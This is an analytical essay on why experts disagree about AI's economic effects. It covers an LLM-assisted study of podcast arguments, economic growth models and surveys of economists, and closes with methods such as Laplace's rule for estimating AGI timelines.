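Bringing opponents together takes months, and only a few people can take part. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) instead compares arguments already made in public, using episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast from April 2018 to March 2026. The podcast features interviews, often two or three hours long, with many prominent AI researchers and executives.

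The researchers treated an opinion as a conclusion supported by premises of five types: definitions, facts about the present or past, forecasts, claims about cause and effect, and value judgments. Two language models, DeepSeek and Claude, independently summarised what each guest had said about AI's risks and effects. A third, GPT-4.1, compared the summaries with the transcript and wrote a final version. The models then split the work the same way to break each summary into conclusions and premises, including unstated premises that a guest's argument seemed to need. This produced 1,943 conclusions about AI risk.

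To study the debate about jobs, Koçak and colleagues paired every optimistic conclusion with every pessimistic one from a different guest, which gave 2,358 pairs. They first used the models to check whether one person could hold both conclusions without contradiction, and the models classified 63% of the pairs as compatible. For example, a guest who thinks AI will eventually create better jobs doesn't contradict one who thinks call-centre workers will soon lose theirs. Much of the apparent disagreement about jobs may come from people talking about different workers or different periods.

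For the remaining pairs, the models searched for premises that couldn't both be true, or value judgments that one person couldn't hold at the same time. They labeled a clash a "root" if it would remain no matter which other disagreement the speakers settled first. The table compares the roots with all the premises in the same arguments, averaged across 833 pairs.

| Type of premise | Share of all premises | Share of root disagreements |
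|---|---|---|
| Forecasts | 18.9% | 47.8% |
| Causal claims | 29.0% | 37.8% |
| Present or past facts | 33.8% | 7.5% |
| Value judgments | 15.8% | 6.7% |
| Definitions | About 2.5% | Under 1% |

Guests talked about facts more than anything else but seldom disagreed about them. They disagreed mostly about predictions and about cause and effect. The optimists' most common argument was that automating routine tasks moves people into higher-level work. Many also pointed out that new jobs have made up for lost ones in the past. Some pessimists replied that this pattern won't repeat because AI automates thinking itself, while others expected the gains to go to a few people. The dispute over whether the pattern will repeat is close to the question of whether AI is another internet, because both depend on whether earlier technologies are a good guide to AI.

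Saying that people disagree mainly because their forecasts differ doesn't explain much, though, since two people who argue about the future of work will naturally make different forecasts. Causal claims are more informative, because researchers can often study the mechanism before the outcome occurs.

### Altman and Dalio on jobs

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and Ray Dalio, an investor, appeared on the podcast more than 300 episodes apart. Both expected automation to eliminate jobs. Altman argued that every technological revolution removes some jobs, improves others and creates new ones, and that AI will make society and individuals much richer. Dalio also thought automation is beneficial on average, but said it widens gaps in wealth and opportunity and that the country needs a plan to deal with it as an emergency.

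The models found four root disagreements. Two were causal: whether the gains will be widely shared, and whether displaced workers will recover without government help. The other two were about values: whether the transition is desirable overall, and whether harm to many people calls for urgent action even if the average person benefits. Data on wages and re-employment could narrow the causal disagreements but couldn't settle how much a society owes the people who lose out.

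This is a useful way to separate the issues, but three of the four roots depend on premises that the models supplied and Dalio never stated. The fourth sets Altman's forecast that individuals will become much richer against Dalio's claim that automation widens wealth gaps. Both can be true, since everyone's income can rise while the richest gain most, so this probably shouldn't count as a disagreement by the study's own standard of incompatibility. The pair is also unusual, because value judgments make up half of its roots but less than 7% of the roots in the whole debate about jobs.

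Koçak and colleagues checked some of the models' work. Two doctoral students analysed 30 of the summaries themselves, then reviewed the 200 chains of reasoning that the models had extracted from them. Both students accepted 196 of the chains without reservation and found nothing invented. This is good evidence that the models can break down a summary accurately. However, the students didn't check which disagreements were roots or whether the models had labelled them correctly. The evidence that those steps are reliable is how often the models agreed with one another, but models can share the same mistakes.

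The study also relies on one podcast, whose host picks the guests and the questions. His interest in technology may bring out forecasts and mechanisms more than moral concerns. Guests may give reasons that sound persuasive instead of the ones that convinced them. The study therefore describes the public argument on that podcast well, but it can't show how often experts in general disagree for each reason.

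### What two rival camps agree on

At a July 2025 workshop, Sayash Kapoor, Thomas Larsen of *AI 2027* and the AI researcher Nicholas Carlini spent two days looking for strong disagreements about the near future and were surprised to find none. Carlini then drafted a joint statement with Kapoor, Larsen, Narayanan, Kokotajlo and Lifland, which Asterisk published that November. In the statement, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues (2025) agree in a heading that AI will be at least as big a deal as the internet, but write below it only that AI "could be at least as transformative".

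They also agree that AI will remain a normal technology until "strong AGI" arrives, meaning systems that can do virtually everything people can, just as well but faster and more cheaply. They all accept that if companies develop and deploy strong AGI within the next decade, the results will not be normal. This is a limited concession from Narayanan and Kapoor, because their argument rests on slow adoption and the condition assumes that strong AGI has already been deployed. They also doubt that a laboratory could build strong AGI without long experience of using AI in the real world.

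The two camps still disagree widely about when it might arrive. When they wrote the statement, the three *AI 2027* authors had median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to outperform the best AI at many jobs for at least another 50 years. The two camps also disagree about what benchmarks show. They all thought AI might beat experts on most existing tests by 2027 or 2028, but Narayanan and Kapoor see this as weak evidence that AI can do the corresponding jobs. The *AI 2027* authors consider some of the tests an important sign of how close AI is to automating AI research.

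The two camps expected much the same world until 2029. They thought people would still do most jobs, AI might still fail to book a flight reliably, and it wouldn't be able to make scientific discoveries independently. AI's results in mathematics already make the last forecast look too cautious, even though both camps shared it. Because the camps agree about this period, many events of the next few years will do little to show which is right about the longer term.

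The statement doesn't represent the whole debate, because none of its signatories shares Acemoglu's view that AI will matter less than the internet over the coming decade. The signatories also agreed on several policies, including independent audits of AI companies, protection for whistleblowers and keeping AI from controlling critical systems. They could support these without first agreeing on how much AI will change the world.

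### Why so few people changed their minds

The small movement in the 2023 debate could be a sign of stubbornness, but several concerned participants did respond to evidence, lowering their forecasts within weeks when governments reacted to GPT-4. Each side cared most about whether its own experts would change their minds and largely discounted the other side's experts, but deferring to people whose judgment you trust can be sensible.

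The way the institute chose participants also made changes of opinion less likely. It wanted people who disagreed strongly, and the sceptics had already spent months discussing such risks in the 2022 tournament without raising their estimates to 1%. Anyone easily persuaded by the arguments would probably have stopped being a sceptic before the project began.

Perhaps the sceptics were justified in keeping their views. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary argued that when a long argument fails to persuade intelligent people with good forecasting records, that is strong evidence against it. Another pointed out that anyone who predicts a break with the past needs a longer argument than someone who expects things to continue. That explains why the concerned group's case is complicated, but doesn't make the case more likely to be true.

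The superforecasters' record is a reason to take them seriously, but it comes from much shorter forecasts. In one large comparison with other forecasters, questions stayed open for an average of 214 days, while this debate was about an event up to 77 years away. The concerned participants knew more about AI, but they had no record of forecasting that far ahead either. Many people on both sides said their own long-term forecasts were very uncertain.

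A lack of decisive evidence explains the result better than either stubbornness or justified confidence. The participants spent two months looking for an observation that would bring their forecasts together by 2030, and the best one they found would close about 5% of the gap. They had little reason to expect eight weeks of discussion to do more. But the lack of evidence doesn't make both forecasts reasonable. A 20% risk and a 0.12% risk are very different claims, and at least one group must have given too much weight to its own way of judging an event that has never happened.

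## Economic models and economists' conditional forecasts

The two sides of the 2023 debate were far apart on the chance of very rapid economic growth. Economists who build a model have to write down the assumptions behind their growth forecast, but this hasn't brought the forecasts closer together. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) reports forecasts in which AI adds anything from 0.1 to 30 percentage points to annual growth over the next decade.

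Cunningham's *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (2025) collects 14 estimates published between 2023 and 2025 by academic economists and organisations such as Goldman Sachs, the OECD, the Penn Wharton Budget Model and the research group Epoch AI. Seven of them cover the range of all 14.

| Estimate | Points added per year | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 0.07 | AI affects 4.6% of tasks within ten years |
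| Penn Wharton | 0.15 | AI affects about 10% of the economy at first |
| OECD | 0.25–0.6 | AI cuts costs by 30% in the tasks it affects |
| Aghion and Bunel | 0.68 | AI affects 30% of tasks within ten years |
| Goldman Sachs | 1.5 | AI could take over up to a quarter of current work |
| Korinek and Suh | 18 | AI can do every task within 20 years |
| Epoch AI | 30 | Huge investment automates most tasks within 20 years |

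The estimates rise roughly with the amount of work their authors assume AI will take over. They also measure different things. The first four mainly concern total factor productivity, Goldman Sachs's is for output per worker, and the last two are growth rates for a whole economy. Korinek and Suh worked out what would follow if AI could do everything, and Ege Erdil, the lead author of Epoch's model, says he doesn't personally expect 30% average growth in the US over the next ten years, so the last two figures aren't forecasts in the ordinary sense.

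These figures are easy to compare incorrectly because some are yearly rates and others are ten-year totals. The gap between Acemoglu's and Korinek's figures is about 250-fold when both are expressed per year. AI Frontiers describes it as 25-fold because it divides a yearly rate by a ten-year total.

### Acemoglu's arithmetic

Acemoglu's estimate rests on Hulten's theorem, a rule for adding up small savings across an economy. If an activity accounts for 5% of all costs and becomes 10% cheaper, the economy can produce the same output with 0.5% fewer resources. The gain from AI is therefore:

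productivity gain = share of tasks affected × average cost saving on those tasks

Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, takes both numbers from earlier studies. Tasks that AI could help with make up 19.9% of the economy, and he assumes firms will find AI profitable for 23% of those within ten years, which gives 4.6% of all tasks. In experiments, AI cut labour costs by an average of 27%. Labour is about 57% of the cost of the affected tasks, so their total cost falls by 15.4%. Multiplying 4.6% by 15.4% gives 0.71% over ten years.

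Sources give his headline result as either 0.71% or 0.66%. The first figure comes from an April 2024 draft, which Cunningham and AI Frontiers quote. The later version of *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*, issued by the National Bureau of Economic Research, gives 0.66% in its abstract, so that is the figure to use. If the share of tasks stayed at 4.6%, the revision lowers the average saving from about 15.4% to about 14.4%, which makes no difference to the wider debate.

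Acemoglu considers even this an upper limit. The experiments mostly tested AI on tasks with a clear measure of success, and he expects smaller savings on harder tasks, such as working out why a patient is coughing. With that adjustment, his estimate falls below 0.53%, close to the 0.55% reported in the press.

### Changing one input at a time

In *AI and Growth* (2024), Aghion and Bunel use Acemoglu's formula but interpret the evidence differently. Putting their preferred inputs into his draft calculation one at a time shows how much each changes the result.

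| Input changed | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Gain over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 0.7% |
| Tasks AI could help with | 19.9% | 60% | 2.1% |
| Share of those where AI is profitable | 23% | 50% | 1.5% |
| Saving in labour costs | 27% | 40% | 1.0% |
| All three | – | – | 6.8% |

The share of tasks AI could help with matters most, but the evidence for the higher figure of 60% isn't clearly better. That figure comes from a study of the abilities that jobs require, and it counts tasks without weighting them by their share of GDP. A different study, which rated individual tasks as Acemoglu's source did, found 18.5%.

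The 23% is probably Acemoglu's weakest input. It comes from a study of computer vision alone, at the prices of the time, so using it for a ten-year forecast assumes that AI won't get cheaper. Aghion and Bunel point out that the study's figure would rise to about 50% within ten years if costs fell by around 22% a year, as the cost of computing had recently done.

The dispute over savings is about which results to use from a few experiments. Acemoglu averaged two results, a 40% gain for professionals doing writing and analysis and a 14% gain for customer-service staff in their first month with an AI assistant. Aghion and Bunel used the 25% gain that the customer-service staff reached after a few months, and also included a 56% gain from an experiment with programmers.

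Each of these changes looks modest, but multiplied together they make the estimate nearly ten times as large. Aghion and Bunel get a range of 0.07 to 1.24 points a year by taking the lowest and highest plausible value of every input. Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) changes only some of the inputs. It doubles the exposed share of the economy to 40% but keeps the 23%, and gets a total gain of 1.5% by 2035 and less than 4% by 2075. The OECD's *Miracle or Myth* adds links between industries, so that cheaper legal work, for example, also lowers costs for the firms that buy it.

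This formula can't produce explosive growth, whatever the inputs. If AI did all human work in every task at no cost, the gain would be 57%, which is labour's entire share, or less than six percentage points a year over a decade. The formula is accurate only for small changes. Acemoglu's result is a reasonable estimate of what today's kind of AI will save in ten years, but it can't be used to judge how likely a much larger change is.

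Aghion and Bunel also tried a method that compares AI with earlier technologies instead of analyzing tasks. US productivity growth rose from 1.4% to 2.2% a year during the digital boom that began in the mid-1990s, and Europe's rose from 1.8% to 3.1% when electricity spread in the 1920s. If AI has the same effect as one of these technologies, annual productivity growth will be 0.8 or 1.3 percentage points higher until adoption is complete. Because the method assumes that AI will match an earlier technology, it can't show whether AI will be another internet.

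### When AI can do every task

Korinek and Suh's *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024) ranks tasks by complexity, defined as the amount of computation they need, and assumes that AI can do every task below a threshold that rises exponentially. The outcome depends on whether complexity has an upper limit. If it has none, people always keep some work, and if enough very complex work remains, wages rise forever.

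*Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) summarises scenarios that differ in the complexity of human work and the speed of AI progress. If there is a limit to how complex human work can be, AI eventually passes it. In the scenario where this takes 20 years, growth rises about tenfold, to 18% a year, and wages fall by about 85%, because a person's work is then worth only what it would cost to have a machine do it. In a more aggressive scenario, AI passes the limit in five years.

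The 18% figure is therefore only as credible as the assumption that AI will master every task in 20 years. Acemoglu could accept the model and still forecast 0.07 percentage points a year, because he expects AI to affect less than 5% of tasks in the coming decade.

### AI that produces ideas

Acemoglu, Aghion and Bunel all estimate what happens when AI makes goods and services more cheaply. Forecasts of much faster growth usually also assume that AI will do research. Research produces ideas, which differ from other products because everyone can use them at once. Unlike a new machine, which helps only the factory that has it, a better design for the machine helps every factory that adopts it.

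Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, review the argument that AI automation could make the world economy grow by more than 30% a year. If an economy doubles its workers and machines but has no new ideas, its output should roughly double. If it also doubles its research effort, it finds better methods. Ideas get harder to find as the easy ones run out, but estimates for the US suggest that each 1% of growth in research effort yields about 0.32% of growth in productivity. Doubling everything would then multiply output by 2 to the power of 1.32, or about 2.5.

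An economy that gets two and a half times the output from twice the inputs can afford to expand even faster the next time. In the past this loop broke down because extra output could buy more machines but not more people. If AI can replace both workers and researchers, investment can increase every input, and growth accelerates. In Erdil and Besiroglu's model, this happens whenever

β + 0.32 > 1

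where β measures how strongly output responds to more workers and machines. A β of 1 means that doubling them doubles output. The condition still holds if doubling them raises output by only a little over 60%.

They also argue that growth could become explosive without any new ideas, if AI workers were cheap enough to multiply quickly. They estimate that the computing power to match one human worker might cost $15,000 a year. At that price, an economy that reinvested 20% of its output would grow by more than 30% a year. But the $15,000 figure depends on a rough estimate of how much computation a human brain does. If the brain does ten times as much, which is also plausible, explosive growth looks unlikely at 2023 prices. The figure also leaves out the cost of robots.

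Erdil and Besiroglu put the chance of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even, but they warn against placing much confidence in that estimate because it relies on models applied far outside the conditions in which economists have tested them. Epoch's later model, the source of the 30% in the table, has a similar weakness. It calculates that a planner with perfect foresight would have invested about $25 trillion in AI in 2025. Epoch estimates that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle spent $448 billion on capital projects that year, less than a fiftieth as much.

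Automated research may also be slower than the equations imply. Aghion and Bunel give the example of AI systems that propose millions of new materials, which laboratories must then test one by one. They expect research to be a lasting source of extra growth but don't estimate how much it will add.

### Bottlenecks

The materials example illustrates the main objection to explosive growth, which is that bottlenecks would hold it back. Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, calls these bottlenecks "weak links", because a chain is only as strong as its weakest one. Computers can invert a matrix almost instantly, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert, as *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) notes. On this view, growth will accelerate only after AI has taken over the vast majority of the weak links.

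Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, look for this pattern in US history. They find that machine productivity in individual tasks has grown at least three percentage points a year faster than human productivity. Automation helps mainly by moving tasks from people to these faster-improving machines, but the tasks that remain limit overall growth. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) cites their results as showing output about 4% higher by 2040 and a growth explosion that might become detectable some time after 2100.

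Their model can also produce rapid growth, reaching 13% by 2040 in the fastest scenario, according to Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026). Bayesian Investor expects at least 30% by then, believing that automation will come sooner than Jones is willing to assume.

Erdil and Besiroglu reply that bottlenecks may still leave room for enormous growth. Suppose AI does 90% of tasks at almost no cost and people do the other 10%. If everyone moves to the remaining tasks, each task gets ten times as much labour as before. Output can then rise tenfold, even if the economy needs every task in fixed proportions. It rises further if plentiful work of one kind can partly make up for scarce work of another. With a degree of substitution within the range economists have measured between labour and capital, output is multiplied by one divided by the square of the share of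 tasks people still do, which in this example is a hundredfold increase.

| Share of tasks AI does | Output multiplied by |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1.2 |
| 50% | 4 |
| 75% | 16 |
| 90% | 100 |

The same formula supports both sides. Automating the first tenth of tasks has little visible effect on output, as Jones would expect, while going from 75% to 90% multiplies output about six times. The time this takes matters just as much. A hundredfold rise in output means growth of 26% a year if it happens over 20 years, but less than 5% a year if it takes a century.

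The calculation relies on assumptions that favour a large effect from AI. It assumes unlimited AI labour for every automated task. If AI supplied only nine times as much work as people had done, output could rise at most tenfold, even if AI could do every task. It also assumes that a displaced accountant can nurse or lay bricks as well as people already in those jobs. Erdil and Besiroglu also concede that they lack good evidence that the share left to people would be as low as 10%.

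Governments can also create bottlenecks, for example by requiring a human doctor to approve each diagnosis. Erdil and Besiroglu think regulation is unlikely to prevent explosive growth, because the rewards for allowing AI would be so large. They cite England's attempt to keep its industrial technology at home by banning the export of machinery and the emigration of skilled workers. Smugglers defeated the bans, and Parliament repealed them in the 1840s. But that episode shows only that a country can't easily stop foreigners from copying its inventions, which is much harder than requiring a licensed doctor in its own hospitals.

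### What economists expect if AI advances rapidly

An economic model shows what follows from its assumptions, but not how likely economists think those assumptions are. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues asked economists directly in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026). Between October 2025 and February 2026, they surveyed 69 economists, 52 people who work in AI companies or on AI policy, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. The survey took eight hours on average.

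Respondents forecast the US economy as they expected it to be, then again assuming that AI's capabilities in 2030 would match one of three scenarios much like those in LEAP's first round. In the moderate scenario, AI can do almost any freelance programming job that takes a person five days, and robotaxis can drive anywhere people can. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks. An ability counted only if AI was as cheap and reliable as a person, whether or not firms were using it yet. On average, the economists gave the slow scenario a 39% chance, the moderate one 47% and the rapid one 14%.

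The table shows each group's median forecast of annual economic growth. The figures for 2030 and 2050 are averages over the preceding five years.

| Group | 2030, all things considered | 2030, rapid AI | 2050, all things considered | 2050, rapid AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
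| Public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

The median economist expects AI to keep growth near its recent rate of about 2.4%. That implies a boost from AI, because government forecasters mostly expect growth to slow as the population ages. By one measure, the typical economist expects this boost to be something like the internet's. Karger and colleagues calculate that the economists' productivity forecasts imply that by 2030 AI's boost will be about half as large as the one from computing in the late 1990s, and that by 2050 it will be equally large.

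Rapid AI progress would add one percentage point to the economists' growth forecast for 2050. If sustained until then, the faster growth would make the economy 25% larger than it would otherwise be. Their 80% interval runs from 1% to 7%, meaning that a typical economist sees a one-in-ten chance of growth below 1% and the same chance of growth above 7%. Both the top of that range and the AI experts' median of 5.3% are far below 30%.

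The economists' most common reason was that useful technologies take decades to spread. They also mentioned ageing, trade wars and shortages of chips and electricity. The respondents who expected the fastest growth tended to stress scientific breakthroughs, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the survey. Acemoglu's calculation leaves out such breakthroughs.

These medians warrant some caution. About 3% of the experts Karger and colleagues contacted completed the survey, and only two of the 69 economists came from the survey's group of especially prominent economists, though adjusting for experience and region made little difference. The survey also displayed past growth prominently beside each question, which may have pulled answers towards it. The 2030 forecasts are a poor test of what rapid AI would do, because they cover growth from 2025 to 2029 and the rapid scenario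 could arrive as late as the end of 2030.

Many economists don't claim to know how much AI will matter. More than 200, including 16 Nobel laureates, signed a statement on AI in July 2026. Korinek, one of its organisers, said it was "extraordinarily difficult to anticipate what will happen next" (Lichtenberg 2026, *We are driving in the fog*).

### Separating capabilities from effects

Karger and colleagues used the scenarios to test whether economists disagree mainly about how capable AI will become or about the effects capable AI would have. LEAP's researchers had separated forecasters' personal uncertainty from the disagreement between them. Karger and colleagues added the scenarios to that split, dividing the variance of all the forecasts into four parts.

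In an invented example, two economists, Ana and Ben, both expect 2% growth unless AI progress is rapid. Ana gives rapid progress a 20% chance and expects 4% growth if it happens. Ben gives it a 60% chance and expects 8%. Each thinks growth could easily be a percentage point higher or lower than forecast in either scenario, which contributes a variance of 1.

Ana and Ben's average probability of rapid progress is 40%. For growth in that scenario, Ana forecasts 4% and Ben 8%. Ben thinks the scenario is three times as likely as Ana does, so his forecast gets three times the weight, and the combined forecast is 7%. That is five percentage points above the forecast for the other scenario, so the variance between scenarios is 0.4 × 0.6 × 5², or 6. Disagreement about the probability of rapid progress accounts for 1 of this, because with the combined growth figures, Ana's probability gives expected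 growth of 3% and Ben's gives 5%, each a point from their average. The other 5 comes from each person's own doubt about which scenario will happen. Their differing growth forecasts for the rapid scenario have a weighted variance of 3, which adds another 1.2 because that scenario has a 40% chance.

| Source of variance | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Own doubt about growth within a scenario | 1.0 | 12% |
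| Disagreement about growth within a scenario | 1.2 | 15% |
| Own doubt about which scenario will happen | 5.0 | 61% |
| Disagreement about how likely the scenarios are | 1.0 | 12% |

Ana and Ben disagree almost equally about capabilities and effects. The real economists' forecasts look very different.

| Forecast | Year | Own doubt within scenario | Disagreement within scenario | Own doubt about scenario | Disagreement about scenario |
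|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economic growth | 2030 | 78.7% | 16.1% | 4.9% | 0.3% |
| | 2050 | 75.3% | 19.4% | 5.0% | 0.3% |
| Share of adults in the labour force | 2030 | 85.2% | 11.6% | 3.0% | 0.2% |
| | 2050 | 56.7% | 39.7% | 3.5% | 0.2% |
| Median household income | 2030 | 92.8% | 7.0% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| | 2050 | 67.9% | 32.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Unemployment | 2030 | 81.0% | 15.3% | 3.4% | 0.2% |
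| | 2050 | 73.7% | 25.3% | 0.9% | 0.1% |
| Wealth of the richest 10% | 2030 | 80.1% | 13.8% | 5.6% | 0.5% |
| | 2050 | 79.0% | 19.0% | 1.8% | 0.1% |

About 5% of the variance in economists' growth forecasts lies between AI scenarios, and nearly all of that comes from individual economists' own doubt about which scenario will happen. Disagreement about the scenarios accounts for 0.3% of the variance, compared with 16.1% for disagreement within them in 2030. Marginal Revolution's *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment* (2026) quotes a summary that puts the between-scenario share at 5.2% but wrongly attributes it to disagreement about AI's capabilities.

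Karger and colleagues conclude that economists differ mainly over AI's effects. Other evidence in the survey supports this. Economists who thought rapid progress more likely forecast only slightly higher growth. When LEAP asked its members similar questions in February 2026, they gave rapid progress a higher probability but made much the same economic forecasts.

### How far the conclusion holds

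Some of the disagreement within scenarios has nothing to do with AI. Two economists who agree on everything about AI may still forecast different growth because one expects less immigration. The slow and moderate scenarios together have an 86% chance, so such disagreements probably account for a good part of the 16.1%.

The share for capabilities is also tiny partly because these economists think capabilities matter little for growth. Suppose Ana and Ben expected rapid AI to add only a fifth as much growth as in the earlier example. They would still put its probability at 20% and 60%, but that disagreement would account for 3% of the variance instead of 12%. The same disagreement would account for much more of the variance among people who expect AI to transform the economy.

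The scenarios also stop at 2030. Two economists might agree that AI will make moderate progress by then, while one expects it to stall afterwards and the other expects it to do every job by 2045. Their forecasts for 2050 would differ because they disagree about future capabilities, but the calculation would count the whole difference as disagreement about effects. This may be why, for the share of adults in the labour force, disagreement within scenarios rises from 11.6% of the variance in 2030 to 39.7% in 2050. It could also rise because effects take time to appear, and the survey can't separate the two explanations.

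The categories are broad even before 2030. The calculation merges the slow and moderate scenarios, so it misses disagreement about which is more likely. This probably matters little for growth, because the economists' medians for the two are only 0.6 points apart. Karger and colleagues point out that one respondent may imagine AI just past the threshold for rapid progress while another imagines AI far beyond it. They think this had a limited effect, because respondents' written reasons suggested that most had similar systems in mind.

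Cunningham looks at the published models and concludes the opposite, writing that the disagreement is "about the AI, not about the economics". The models largely support this. Acemoglu assumes AI will affect 4.6% of tasks in ten years, while Korinek and Suh assume it can do all of them in 20, and this difference explains most of the gap between their results. Still, Acemoglu's 4.6% would be 19.9% if firms found AI profitable wherever it could help, so his figure is partly a judgment about cost.

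The survey gives better evidence about what people forecast when they accept the same capabilities. The economists were asked to assume that AI would surpass humans at most tasks by 2030, and do so cheaply, but they still forecast 3.5% growth for 2050. Scepticism about the technology is therefore unlikely to be the only reason their forecasts are modest. METR's pilot found a similar pattern among superforecasters.

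But AI could surpass people at most tasks without replacing them at all tasks, and the bottleneck calculation shows how much can depend on the tasks people keep. Two economists could both accept the rapid scenario and reach very different forecasts if one expects people to keep a quarter of all tasks until 2050 and the other expects them to keep a tenth. Their forecasts combine a judgment about AI's capabilities with a judgment about how much the economy depends on the tasks AI can't do. Future surveys could separate the two by asking economists to forecast growth in 2050 for a stated share of tasks that AI can do in that year.

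## Judging without data: intuition, base rates and the choice of comparison

Karger and colleagues asked economists to forecast growth in a world where AI surpasses people at most tasks. Nobody had data from such a world. The economists could use models and history, but each still had to judge which number seemed right. Everyone who places AI on the Technological Richter Scale has to make the same kind of judgment. How reliable these judgments are depends on the kind of event, and psychologists have a fairly good account of when to trust them.

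### When intuition works

Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein wrote *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) together after years in rival schools of thought. Klein had studied fire commanders who made good decisions under time pressure, while Kahneman had run experiments that showed how often intuition fails. They expected to disagree but mostly agreed. Both accept that skilled intuition is a form of recognition, in which something about a situation reminds an expert of what they learned from similar ones.

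This can happen only if the environment is regular enough for visible signs to go with particular outcomes, and the expert has learned those signs through long practice with prompt, clear feedback. Nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit met both conditions. They could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before the blood test came back positive, although at first they couldn't explain how. Stock traders don't meet the first condition, because if public information reliably predicted a share's price, the price would already reflect it.

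Kahneman and Klein say the same of long-term political forecasts. They rely on a 2005 study by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, in which highly educated experts predicted political events no better than newspaper readers. They conclude that history is too complex to forecast, and ask how anyone could have known what the 20th century would be like if Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been born female. That conclusion goes a little further than Tetlock's evidence, which shows only that expertise didn't help.

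A forecaster's confidence is a poor guide to accuracy. According to Kahneman and Klein, people feel sure when their information fits together well, even if it is flimsy. Larrick and Feiler (*Expertise in Decision Making*, 2015) report that people who are 90% confident in a prediction are typically right about 70% of the time. People also replace hard questions with easier ones without noticing. Most people who hear that a student could read fluently at age four predict equally exceptional university grades, though early reading is a weak predictor of later grades. Someone impressed by a chatbot's answers, or annoyed by its blunders, could make the same mistake when predicting its effect on the economy.

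### Three forecasts about AI

Forecasts of next year's test scores nearly meet both conditions. Scores on many AI benchmarks have risen fairly steadily, and a forecaster who makes 30 predictions in January can check most of them by December. Researchers keep replacing tests that have become too easy, so the pattern may not last, but practice should help forecasters. Even Narayanan and Kapoor, in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), accept that a good record of predicting AI milestones is evidence of skill at predicting more of them.

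Adoption in five years is harder to judge. Many technologies have spread slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again, so there is some regularity to learn, but an analyst gets little feedback to learn it from. If she waits for the result of each five-year forecast before making the next, she will complete six in a 30-year career, possibly about six different technologies. She can study past cases instead, but then she is relying more on records than on intuition.

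Forecasts of AI's place in history meet neither condition. Nobody has watched several technologies on the scale of electricity arrive, and it may take decades to find out who was right about AI. These forecasts most resemble long-term political forecasts, which Kahneman and Klein say are made in a "zero-validity" environment. An expert's feeling that AI is "another internet" or "another Industrial Revolution" is therefore very weak evidence by itself.

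The same people often make all three kinds of forecast. An AI researcher who has correctly predicted several years of test results has some reason to be confident about next year's, but may feel just as confident about 2040. Kahneman and Klein call it "fractionated expertise" when professionals are skilled at some of their tasks but not others, and they think it is normal. An auditor, for example, may be good at checking unpaid invoices and much worse at spotting fraud.

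Formulas often do better than people when the patterns are weak. In a review of 136 studies, mostly in medicine and clinical psychology, formulas beat human judges in 63, did about as well in 65 and did worse in eight. But building a good formula requires many similar cases and conditions that won't change much, and forecasters have neither when judging AI's place in history.

Kahneman and Klein's conditions apply to intuitive judgments. A long argument about AI is different, because other people can check each step, even if they can't check the conclusion for decades.

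### Laplace's rule of succession

One way to avoid intuition is to work out what a person should believe if they know almost nothing. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow, for someone who knows only that it has risen every day so far. He assumed that each day has the same unknown chance of a sunrise, and that before the first day every value of that chance, from 0% to 100%, is equally likely. The probability of success on the next trial is then:

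(successes so far + 1) / (trials so far + 2)

The added numbers have the same effect as one earlier success and one earlier failure. After three sunrises in three days, the rule gives a 4/5 chance of another the next day, which is more sensible than certainty.

The same rule can estimate when researchers will build AGI. AI research is usually dated from a 1956 workshop at Dartmouth College, so by 2026 the field had gone 70 years without success. The chance of success in the next year is 1/72, and the chance of failure is 71/72. If that year also fails, the chance of failure in the following one rises to 72/73, and so on. The chance of failing in all of the next 14 years is:

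71/72 × 72/73 × 73/74 × … × 84/85 = 71/85

Nearly everything cancels out. The chance of success by 2040 is the remaining 14/85, or about 16%.

This depends on treating each year as one trial, so it is less objective than it looks. Suppose that the total amount of AI research ever done has doubled every seven years since 1956, now stands at 100,000 researcher-years, and will keep growing at the same rate. By 2040 the total would be 400,000. The table shows what Laplace's rule gives for different kinds of trial.

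| One trial is | Trials so far | Further trials by 2040 | Chance of AGI by 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A year | 70 | 14 | 16% |
| A month | 840 | 168 | 17% |
| One researcher working for a year | 100,000 | 300,000 | 75% |
| A doubling of all research so far | 10 | 2 | 15% |

Counting in months instead of years hardly changes the answer, but counting in researcher-years raises it from 16% to 75%. Counting researcher-years assumes that a year of one person's work is as likely to produce AGI today as it was in 1960. Counting doublings assumes that each new step takes twice as much total work as the last. Seventy years without AGI can't show which assumption is right, so a forecaster using the rule must still make a substantial judgment about how research works.

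### Davidson's refinement

A worse problem with Laplace's rule is that it gives a 50% chance of success before the first trial. Davidson (2021) set out to fix this in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*. Applied to AI in 1956, the rule would have given a 50% chance of AGI within a year and a 91% chance within ten. Even someone who knew nothing about computers would have known that ambitious research projects rarely succeed in their first year. The rule starts so optimistic that it is still too optimistic after decades of failure.

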